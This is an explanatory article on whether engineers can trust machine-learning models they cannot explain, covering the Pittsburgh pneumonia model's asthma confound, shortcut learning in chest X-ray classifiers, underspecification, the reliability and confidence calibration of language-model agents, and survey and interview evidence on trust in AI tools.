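# Can engineers trust AI models they cannot explain? Interpretability and the decision to deploy

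## The accurate hospital model that its makers would not use

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its input to its output. A model here is a formula or program that turns facts about a case into a prediction. Its makers choose its general form, and a computer then trains it by adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions fit a collection of past cases. To measure how well the model predicts, the makers test it on cases they kept out of training, called the held-out test set.

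An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read directly how each input changes the output. A black-box (or opaque) model is one that people cannot follow from input to output, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that engineers produce afterwards with a separate method, without changing the model.

Black-box models have often predicted more accurately than models people can explain, but decision-makers have hesitated to use them. Researchers still retell one such case, from a pneumonia project in Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s.

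### What the models were for

Physicians at the University of Pittsburgh worked with machine-learning researchers there and at Carnegie Mellon to find out which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how a physician unsure about a patient would consult the model, which would ideally need only a few findings and be simple enough to work out on paper. The model would mainly predict the patient's probability of death. High-risk patients would go into hospital, and low-risk patients would go home with antibiotics. Home treatment was also much cheaper, at no more than $421 a case in 1994 compared with about $7,500 in hospital, according to figures used in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues,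 2005).

The team worked with two sets of patient records. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) covers the larger set, and the 2005 paper covers the smaller.

| | Larger dataset | Smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14,199, all treated in hospital | 2,287, treated in hospital or at home |
| Source | 78 US hospitals, 1987–1988 | Five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, 1991–1994 |
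| Training / test patients | 9,847 / 4,352 | 1,601 / 686 |
| Outcome | Death in hospital | Death within 30 days, intensive care or a severe complication |

The most accurate model was a neural network, which was compared with logistic regression, the standard method in medicine. Such comparisons usually use AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a patient who died or did badly) above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Rich Caruana helped train the network as a graduate student. Two decades later, his paper with Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), reported an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. On the other, the network was ahead by about 0.02.

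The bigger gap probably overstates the network's advantage. Its two figures match the 2005 results on the smaller dataset (0.863 and 0.774), where the predicted outcome was broader than death. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 on that dataset when trained on only 800 patients but did worse when trained on all 1,601, and Cooper and colleagues suspect this was because of how it selected its variables. A set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851 on the same test patients, close enough to the network's score that chance could explain the difference. On the larger dataset, the 1997 report instead measured the share of patients who died among those a model had predicted would survive, and all eight methods were within one percentage point of each other.

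What did separate the models was whether anyone could read them. Logistic regression multiplies each finding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total z into a probability:

P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

If x₁ stands for asthma (1 for yes, 0 for no), then asthma affects the prediction of a basic model of this kind only through the weight b₁. A weight of −0.3, for example, would multiply the predicted odds of death by about 0.74 for every patient with asthma, whatever their other conditions.

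A neural network has no such number to look up. The one in the 1997 report passed 63 inputs through eight intermediate units to a single output, using about 600 weights. Each intermediate unit takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, so the effect of asthma depends on the patient's age, blood pressure and every other input. The model that scored 0.863 was much larger, averaging ten networks with 15,104 weights each. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that it was difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it had learned, or to add medical knowledge that the data lacked.

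### The asthma rule

One of the competing methods was a program that learned rules. A typical rule predicted low risk if the patient was under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood was above 47.5. The clinicians wanted no more than about one death per hundred patients labelled low-risk, and the rules could meet that limit. Ambrosino and colleagues report that, at one setting, the rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of those patients died.

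One night, the program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the researchers took it to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but they said the pattern was probably real. They explained that asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals treat those with pneumonia as high-risk, often sending them straight to intensive care. This attention worked so well, in their view, that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients. The 2015 paper gives the intensive-care explanation as fact, but in Caruana's account it began as the doctors' best reconstruction.

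So the rule was true of the records, but acting on it could have killed people. The records showed patients' risk of death with hospital care, while deciding whom to send home requires knowing their risk without it. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues stated as a condition of their method that a patient very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They had little choice but to assume this, since the larger dataset held only hospital patients and a trial that sent people home at random would have been unethical. The assumption failed for asthmatics, whose risk was low because of the treatment they would have lost if sent home. Statisticians call this confounding, a misleading link between two things (here asthma and survival) that arises because a third factor affects both or alters the outcome. The test score did not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics in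 the test set had received the same care.

According to *Interpretable machine learning*, a 2019 paper on definitions of the term, asthmatics would have lost priority for a hospital bed if doctors had used the model without inspecting it. It is hard to say how many patients would have been in danger.

Caruana says only that the model might have suggested that asthmatics did not need hospital admission. Asthma was one of 46 findings the model used, so an asthmatic with dangerously low blood pressure would presumably still have scored as high-risk. Asthmatics who looked fairly well on arrival were the most likely to be wrongly sent home.

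Whether the model was right depended on its intended use. The same pattern would have been useful to an insurer forecasting deaths under ordinary care. Caruana points out that such an insurer should count asthmatics as lower-risk, because under ordinary care they are.

### Why the team refused the network

Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma rule, but nobody ever saw the rule inside it. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the network had certainly found it too. In 2017 Caruana said he was "pretty sure" it had. Retellings tend to omit that this was an inference. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), for instance, describes the researchers as finding the fault by examining the network itself.

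The inference was a good one, because the network had trained on the same patients, with asthma among its inputs, and logistic regression had also learned the pattern. The team could also have checked by changing the asthma entry from yes to no for the same patients and seeing how the network's predicted risk changed, but that check works only if someone already suspects that the model handles asthma wrongly.

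The team said it rejected the network mainly because it could not find out what else needed fixing. The asthma fault alone would not have ruled the network out, because there were ways to address it. Caruana and colleagues list three: retrain the network without asthmatics, remove asthma from the inputs, or relabel the asthmatics in the data as if they had died. All three have drawbacks. They admit that the last confuses receiving care with dying, and by 2017 Caruana was warning that removing such variables does not solve the problem. (A likely reason is that other inputs, such as wheezing, indicate who has asthma.) But the team had no way to find similar faults. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, and the network had learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. This example was hypothetical, but the team could not rule it out or list the other possibilities.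 Although the network had been a strong candidate for a clinical trial, the team decided to go forward only with models that people could read, even at a lower AUC.

Logistic regression was one of these, and it had the same fault, but anyone could see its negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number. The size of a positive weight had to come from medical judgement, because hardly any asthmatics in the data had gone without prompt care. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) presented a simple tool for the same decision, a rule derived from 14,199 inpatients that sorted patients into five classes. Michael Fine was also the pneumonia specialist on the Pittsburgh project.

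Readable models did not show the team everything, either. The rule learner happened to print a rule about asthma but none about chest pain or heart disease, so the team found the asthma problem partly by luck. Similar patterns for the other two conditions went unnoticed until Caruana and others refitted the data with a newer kind of readable model in 2015. Their finding supports the refusal to use the network, since it makes it likely that the network had other faults of the same kind.

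Rejecting the network meant forgoing some benefit, though nobody knows how much. In 2005 Cooper and colleagues, Caruana among them, estimated what the network might have achieved on the 686 test patients in the smaller dataset. Doctors had treated 280 of them at home, while the network would have kept 394 at home. Five patients in each group did badly. The network would also have sent to hospital 18 patients whom doctors had treated at home, three of whom later had a severe complication, needed intensive care or died. Scaled up to emergency departments across the United States, the reduction in admissions would save about $1.5 billion a year.

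These figures assume that patients treated in hospital would have done just as well at home, which had already proved false for patients with asthma. Of the 394 patients the network would have kept at home, 132 had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues say that their assumptions almost certainly do not hold exactly, and they call for experiments. No one ever measured how many lives the network might have saved or how many deaths it might have caused.

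Caruana has since come to think that the pneumonia data were typical. He told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model anyone has trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the model's purpose. The claim is sweeping, and he develops the readable alternative, but he has spent some thirty years looking at such models.

The Pittsburgh team had an easier choice than many later teams because it also had readable models that were nearly as accurate. Where the opaque model is much better, or no readable model can do the job, rejecting the opaque model may harm more people than using it would.

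## Why a good test score does not show where a model will fail

A held-out test measures how well a model does on average on cases collected in the same way as its training cases. A good score predicts fairly well how the model will do on more cases of that kind. It does not show which cases the model will get wrong, and it may stop applying when the cases in use differ from the training and test cases, which engineers call a distribution shift. The shift can come from a new hospital or camera, or from people acting on the model's predictions, as doctors would have done in Pittsburgh.

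### When good care hides the risk

An invented example shows how the asthma pattern causes harm. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die with intensive care, that 20% would die without it, and that every asthmatic in the records received it. Other patients receive ordinary hospital care, and 11% of them die. A model trained on these records predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else. The hospital then starts sending home anyone with a predicted risk below 8%, which includes the asthmatics.

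| Invented example | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Care in the records | Intensive care | Ordinary hospital care |
| Model's prediction | 5% | 11% |
| Deaths per 1,000 in the test set | 50 | 110 |
| Care once doctors follow the model | Home | Ordinary hospital care |
| Deaths per 1,000 in use | 200 | 110 |

The model's prediction for asthmatics is exactly right on the test set, but using it causes 150 extra deaths per 1,000 asthmatics. A better training method would not have helped, because the dangerous prediction scores better on the test. A model that predicted asthmatics' true untreated risk of 20% would have a mean squared error of 0.070 on the asthmatic test patients, compared with 0.0475 for the model that predicts 5%.

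The reason is that a model of this kind estimates an average over whatever treatments patients happened to get:

P(death | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × P(death | x, t)

Here x is the kind of patient and t is the treatment. For asthmatics the sum is 1 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.20 = 0.05. Because home care has a weight of zero, the records would look the same if its 20% were 2% or 90%. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) points out that when one kind of patient always gets the same treatment, a prediction of how they would do under another depends entirely on the model's built-in assumptions, and decisions that rely on it "can be arbitrarily wrong".

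Statisticians have methods for estimating the number the hospital needs. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) describes a way to predict outcomes as if nobody had received a certain treatment, for use where treatment patterns will differ from those in the training data. But such methods normally require data that include some untreated patients of every kind, and hardly any of the Pittsburgh asthmatics went untreated.

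In the invented example, the hospital would eventually notice the error, since asthmatics would die at four times the predicted rate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case where the usual monitoring would miss the harm. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, whom it expects to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's AUC goes up.

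Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody. They also prove that a model is useless for treatment decisions if it is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed rates, both before and after it starts to guide treatment. Its predictions could stay right only if the new treatment choices changed nobody's outcome. A drop in accuracy after deployment can therefore be a good sign, because if doctors save the patients whom a model marks as likely to die, its predictions for those patients turn out wrong.

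A model can also pick up on doctors' decisions about which tests to order. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a new model to the pneumonia data in 2015, it predicted a lower risk for patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can indicate kidney damage. Doctors had probably skipped the test for people who looked healthy. A hospital that tests everyone would have no missing results for the model to use.

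### Shortcuts in X-ray images

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the collected data but not where the model will be used. Medical image models are prone to shortcuts because an image contains much besides the disease. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) collected several early examples in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*. One skin-cancer model was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it. Another model detected hip fractures partly from the scanner type and whether staff had marked the scan "urgent".

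Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

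Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). Mount Sinai supplied 91% of all the images with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of those without. A rule that ignores the lungs and rates every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image reaches an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that rule cannot help, the network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. So the network did about as well in Indiana as it did inside either training hospital. The 0.931 was misleading because much of it came from telling the two hospitals apart.

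X-rays contain many clues to the hospital they came from. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. But the network did not need the token, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

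This showed that a network could recognise the hospital. To test whether pneumonia networks use that information, the team built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
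|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks scored on data from the hospitals they were trained on, and the worse they scored on data from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia (the 95% confidence interval for the lowest figure runs from 0.552 to 0.730). But the pattern holds in both directions and is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

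Two years later, research groups hurried to build models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and many of them made the same mistake in a worse form. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models using the methods in the published papers. The positive images were 408 X-rays from journal figures and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH. No source supplied both, so a model could separate positive from negative images by any feature that differed between the sources. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the models lost half their predictive performance.

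DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to see what the models were using. Swapping the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray lowered the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the positive one and raised them for the negative one, by much more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive set, also raised the predicted odds. Collecting all the images from one region of Spain did not solve the problem, because models trained on those images did badly on the other dataset.

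Testing at a new hospital catches many shortcuts, but some work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found similar differences in patient positioning in both of their datasets, so even the performance that held up on the new data may have come partly from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues give a clearer example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays with this diagnosis show one. A network that learned to spot tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss new emergency patients who don't have a tube yet.

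Later work on COVID-19 images suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. It reports telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, and none of these in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Such networks can only find the shortcuts somebody thought to look for. Having more data does not by itself solve the problem, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which lists shortcuts among the major reasons why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models.

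### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

In the cases so far, the data favoured the wrong pattern, and a second model trained in the same way would probably have had the same fault. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes faults that vary between models trained in the same way. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models with equally good scores on held-out data.

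Let P be the distribution of the test cases and Q the distribution of cases in the field. For a model f, with a penalty ℓ for the error on each case, the two expected losses are:

L_P(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ℓ(f(x), y)]

L_Q(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼Q [ℓ(f(x), y)]

The test loss L_P and the loss in the field are averages of the same penalties, but L_P weights cases by how often they occur in the test distribution P, while the field loss weights them by how often they occur in the field distribution Q. A kind of case that almost never occurs in P adds almost nothing to L_P, whatever the model does with it, but it may be common in Q. Two models can also have the same L_P and perform very differently in the field if two clues always appear together in P. One model can rely on the first clue and the other on the second, and their scores differ only when Q separates the clues.

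D'Amour and colleagues show this first in a textbook model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only that difference. β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.3 a day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But the first pair gives a peak with about 23% of the population infected, and the second about 40%. D'Amour and colleagues plot an example in which two equally good fits predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

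They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones, so an engineer who chose the copy with the best test score could not count on getting the one that handled pixelation best.

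The effect was milder on ObjectNet, a less artificial test than heavy pixelation, which uses photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The spread between copies was only about twice that on the ordinary test. A larger and more accurate classifier did much better on pixelated images (55.5%), but its copies still differed noticeably on low-contrast ones. More worryingly, ten copies of a network that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. A clinic that bought such a camera could not have told from the standard test which copy it had.

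### Language models and agents

With those classifiers, at least, the same image normally gets the same answer every time. A language model may answer the same request differently on each attempt. An agent, which is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, may also take a different route each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates two parts of a model's error with a standard formula:

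error = bias² + variance

Bias is a model's tendency to give the same wrong answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. If an agent always fails at the same task, a tester can find that task and keep the agent away from it. If its failures vary between attempts, the agent may fail tomorrow at a task it passed today.

The most thorough measurements are in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. They ran each agent on each task five times and switched off deliberate randomness where the provider allowed it.

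Their measure of consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore have very different consistency scores. An agent that solves the same 60% of tasks every time scores 1, while one with a 60% chance of solving each task scores 0.04, and nobody can say in advance which tasks it will get right. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

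People also cannot always tell which conditions will be hard for an agent. Human ideas of difficulty are some guide, since accuracy fell from GAIA's easiest level to its hardest. But most agents recovered well from simulated server errors and timeouts, while several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA when the same question was worded casually, with typos and abbreviations. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suggest that on open-ended tasks, a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to search differently, and the misunderstanding then grows.

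They treat predictability as separate from accuracy and divide it into calibration and discrimination. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether, for example, tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether successes get higher confidence than failures, again using AUC. An agent that reports 70% confidence for every task and succeeds at 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone decide which results to check.

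Calibration, or how accurately models estimate how often they fail, has clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination, or how well they recognise when they fail, has improved on τ-bench, though from a low base. For most of the models there, keeping only the confident answers worked no better than keeping answers at random. On GAIA, discrimination has not improved noticeably, and some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

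Rabanser and colleagues accept that the problem would disappear if models improved until agents never failed, since such agents would be perfectly predictable, but they argue that agents are still far from this on realistic tasks. Over the two years their models span, accuracy rose steadily while their overall reliability score rose only a little. Their evidence is limited because the two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team used only one set of supporting software for each. Faulty tests can also make agents look worse than they are. Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 contained errors, and agents looked better calibrated once the team left those out, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer counts as overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

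Errors can also build up over long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time; at 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. This is a simplification, because real agents catch some of their mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues discuss compounding errors but do not measure them. They give the example of Microsoft, which limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after long ones had gone badly wrong.

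Agents' stated confidence is a poor early warning that a task is going wrong. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long tasks, mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. Confidence at the last step was closer to the success rate but still much too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates that agents made before starting tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews they made after finishing, although the difference was not always significant. One possible explanation, from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), is that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. However, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

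Even inflated confidence can help engineers decide which results to check first if it is higher for successes than for failures. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a study of agents that judge their own progress at physical tasks, most models' confidence still distinguished success from failure to some extent within a single attempt, but Gemini's was close to chance. A model's internal activity may provide a better signal. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared several ways of predicting whether an agent had succeeded, across nine combinations of model and task environment. Methods that read the network's internal activity did best in all nine, while the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words were the weakest signal. Most users of the leading commercial models cannot apply these methods because the providers do not give them access to the internal activity.

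## What engineers mean when they say they do not trust a model

An engineer who does not trust a model may know what is wrong with it or only suspect that something is. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that researchers often recommended interpretability as a way to create trust without defining trust. He argued that if trust only meant confidence that a model predicts well, people could trust a sufficiently accurate model without understanding how it works.

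Lipton considers several other meanings. People may feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding has no practical use. They may be confident that a model will perform well at its real task, not only on the test. For example, someone might trust a crime-forecasting model to predict accurately but not to account for racial bias in its training data. Or they may feel comfortable giving up control to the model, and then it matters which cases the model gets right as well as how many.

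Suppose a doctor and a model each misread 50 out of 1,000 scans, so each is 95% accurate whether or not they misread the same ones. If they misread the same 50, the hospital loses nothing by letting the model work alone, because a doctor who reviewed its work would miss the same mistakes. If they misread different scans, the doctor would have read the model's 50 correctly, so a review could catch those mistakes.

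### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review, gives the example of a physician who relies on a model by accepting its predictions. Trust and reliance can occur separately. A nurse may follow a model she doubts because hospital rules require it, and a manager may trust a model that nobody uses. Calibrated trust, which the review links to 2004 work by Lee and See, means relying on a model where it is reliable and not elsewhere.

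*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust more exactly. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe the model can keep it and accept the risk that it won't. The contract is whatever the person expects of the model, such as "it will not label a patient low-risk if they would be in danger at home". The paper argues that the contract must be stated, because a model can keep one contract and break another. It also holds that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task does not measure trust.

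Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted, or calibrated, if it is caused by the model's ability to keep the contract. Trust in a good model is therefore unwarranted if people would have trusted a bad one just as much. To test this, a researcher can measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure again. If the trust stays the same, something else was causing it, perhaps a polished interface. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate.

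Distrust can be warranted too, and it can make an imperfect model useful. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that gives the right yes-or-no answer only half the time. Suppose it is right for 90% of one group of loan applicants and 10% of another group of the same size. Without changing the model, a loan officer who knows this can accept its answers for the first group, reverse them for the second, and be right 90% of the time.

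Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its behaviour. To have warranted trust in the reasoning, a person must understand how the model reaches its answers and already have some idea of what good reasoning would look like. A layperson could follow every step of a small decision tree for a technical problem and still be unable to judge it. Warranted trust in the behaviour requires a trustworthy test, with cases like those the model will meet in use. The pneumonia networks that partly learned to recognise hospitals scored well on a test without such cases.

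Even well-founded trust can go out of date. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares AI tools to a kitchen knife that keeps changing shape, weight and edge, so the cook has to relearn it every time. A programmer who has learned where one version of a model fails may have to start again with the next.

### Four questions that evidence can answer

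An engineer can test "I don't trust it" only by breaking it into four narrower questions: on which inputs will the model fail, how badly, will anyone notice, and can engineers fix it? The two kinds of model in Pittsburgh very probably had the same fault, but the answers to these questions differed between them.

| Question | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| On which inputs will it fail? | Probably asthmatics; nobody could list the others | Asthmatics, as the negative weight showed |
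| How badly? | Doctors might send home someone who needs intensive care | The same |
| Will anyone notice? | Not from the test score | Yes, before use, if someone reads the weights |
| Can engineers fix it? | Only the faults they already suspect | Yes, by changing the weight |

The first three answers can be combined in a rough estimate of the harm a model will do:

expected harm = Σᵢ fᵢ × (1 − cᵢ) × hᵢ

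Here fᵢ is how often a fault of kind i occurs, cᵢ is the chance that someone catches it in time, and hᵢ is the harm if nobody does. Suppose one fault affects 20 cases in 1,000 and staff catch 95% of them, while another affects 2 cases in 1,000 and staff catch none. The first leaves one uncaught error per 1,000 cases and the second leaves two. If those errors are equally harmful, the rarer fault does twice as much harm, although it lowers the model's accuracy by only a tenth as much. But the sum includes only the faults that somebody has thought of, and the Pittsburgh team rejected its network because the team could not list every fault.

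### How the questions come up at work

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) draws on interviews with 22 people at 20 companies in banking, healthcare, transport and other industries. It sorts the people around a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders design the model, test it and connect it to the company's data. Breakers, who include physicians, business analysts, product managers and auditors, use their knowledge of the field, the product or the law to look for faults. Consumers, such as doctors and bank representatives, use the model's output to make decisions. One person may have several of these roles.

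Builders and breakers often look for failures by collecting cases where they know how the model should behave, along with unusual cases that might confuse it. The head of machine learning at an internet company, who oversees more than 50 models, said her team can rule out some failures by constraining a model so that, for example, a higher school grade average never counts against anyone. People who use the model can understand that guarantee even if they cannot follow the rest of its calculations.

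Experts' expectations can also be wrong. The head of a consulting firm said that most of what his clients believed about their data was true, but some of it was "superstition". So when a model and an expert disagree, someone has to find out which is right. Distrusting the model whenever it contradicts an expert would also mean rejecting it when it has found something new.

Some practitioners worry about how badly a model might fail. A physician who works on models that predict hospital deaths said that high accuracy was not enough. His team also tries to prevent "catastrophic misclassification", such as failing to treat a critically ill patient. The technology chief of a software company thought that human forecasters are often wrong but rarely by much, whereas a model with no information about how large demand could reasonably be might be wrong by orders of magnitude.

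Some interviewees thought people ask too much of models. The head of machine learning pointed out that her team knows what data a model has seen and which inputs it uses, while nobody can tell whether a human decision-maker is taking a person's skin colour into account. This is a fair argument against rejecting a model only because it is opaque, since the alternative is often a human whose reasoning is also opaque. It does not show that the model is safe, though, because people have much more experience of how other people go wrong than of how models do.

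Whether anyone notices a failure and whether engineers can fix it also depend on the software and testing tools around the model. A data scientist described a problem that might have come from the model or from the software around it, and said the gruelling part was working out which. At one bank, it could take several days to see the results of a check on two years of past data. The physician complained that the available tools are inadequate for continuing to test a model once it is in use.

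Some of the demand for explanations had little to do with whether the model was right. An engineer who worked on a model for detecting faults in oil pumps said that stopping a pump costs money, so the operator's manager will ask why it stopped, and the operator needs an answer even if the alarm was correct. Banks have to tell customers why they refused a loan, and their sales staff want to know what would turn a refusal into an approval.

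Hong and colleagues also found that interpretability work builds trust between colleagues. One data scientist in banking spent years giving the legal, compliance and audit teams charts and information they could use to defend his models to their own superiors. As they came to trust his work, his team gained more freedom to choose models and faced fewer demands for monitoring. Builders also meet breakers early on to agree on which inputs make sense, partly because auditors who help choose the inputs are easier to convince later.

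Jacovi and colleagues would call this kind of trust warranted only if it would have fallen had the models been worse, and the interviews cannot show whether it would have. Some interviewees implied that simply having an explanation reassured people, because they took it as a sign that the builders had been careful. A user-experience researcher worried that people trust AI because those around them do, and then build new systems on assumptions nobody has checked.

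The interviews are better evidence of what kinds of concern exist than of how common they are. Hong and colleagues started with people they knew and asked them to suggest others (snowball sampling), looking for people who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to explain models to others. Such people were likely to think the subject important. Most were data scientists, so the study often reports what builders believe consumers want. For example, a data scientist working on intensive-care models predicted that clinicians would never want to use a model without explanations. The study also left out fully automated systems and came before programmers began using language models every day.

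### What programmers say about AI tools

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, received about 49,000 responses to its 2025 annual survey, which covered AI tools. *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* (Waters, 2026) reports that 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33% trusted it, and only 3% trusted it highly. Yet 47% used AI tools every day. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey*, 43% trusted the tools' accuracy and 31% were sceptical.

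Stack Overflow cautions in *A look back before we look forward* (2026) that a neutral answer option added in 2025 affected the comparison between those two years. The new option could explain some of the fall in trust, but not the rise in distrust, because it should draw people away from both sides.

Trust also varied between countries. According to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. Developers in these countries may use the tools for different work, but the tools are unlikely to be more than twice as reliable in India as in Germany, so at least some of this trust is probably not calibrated.

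Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* asked people how far they trusted what AI tools and agents produced for them at work, and 14,304 answered.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
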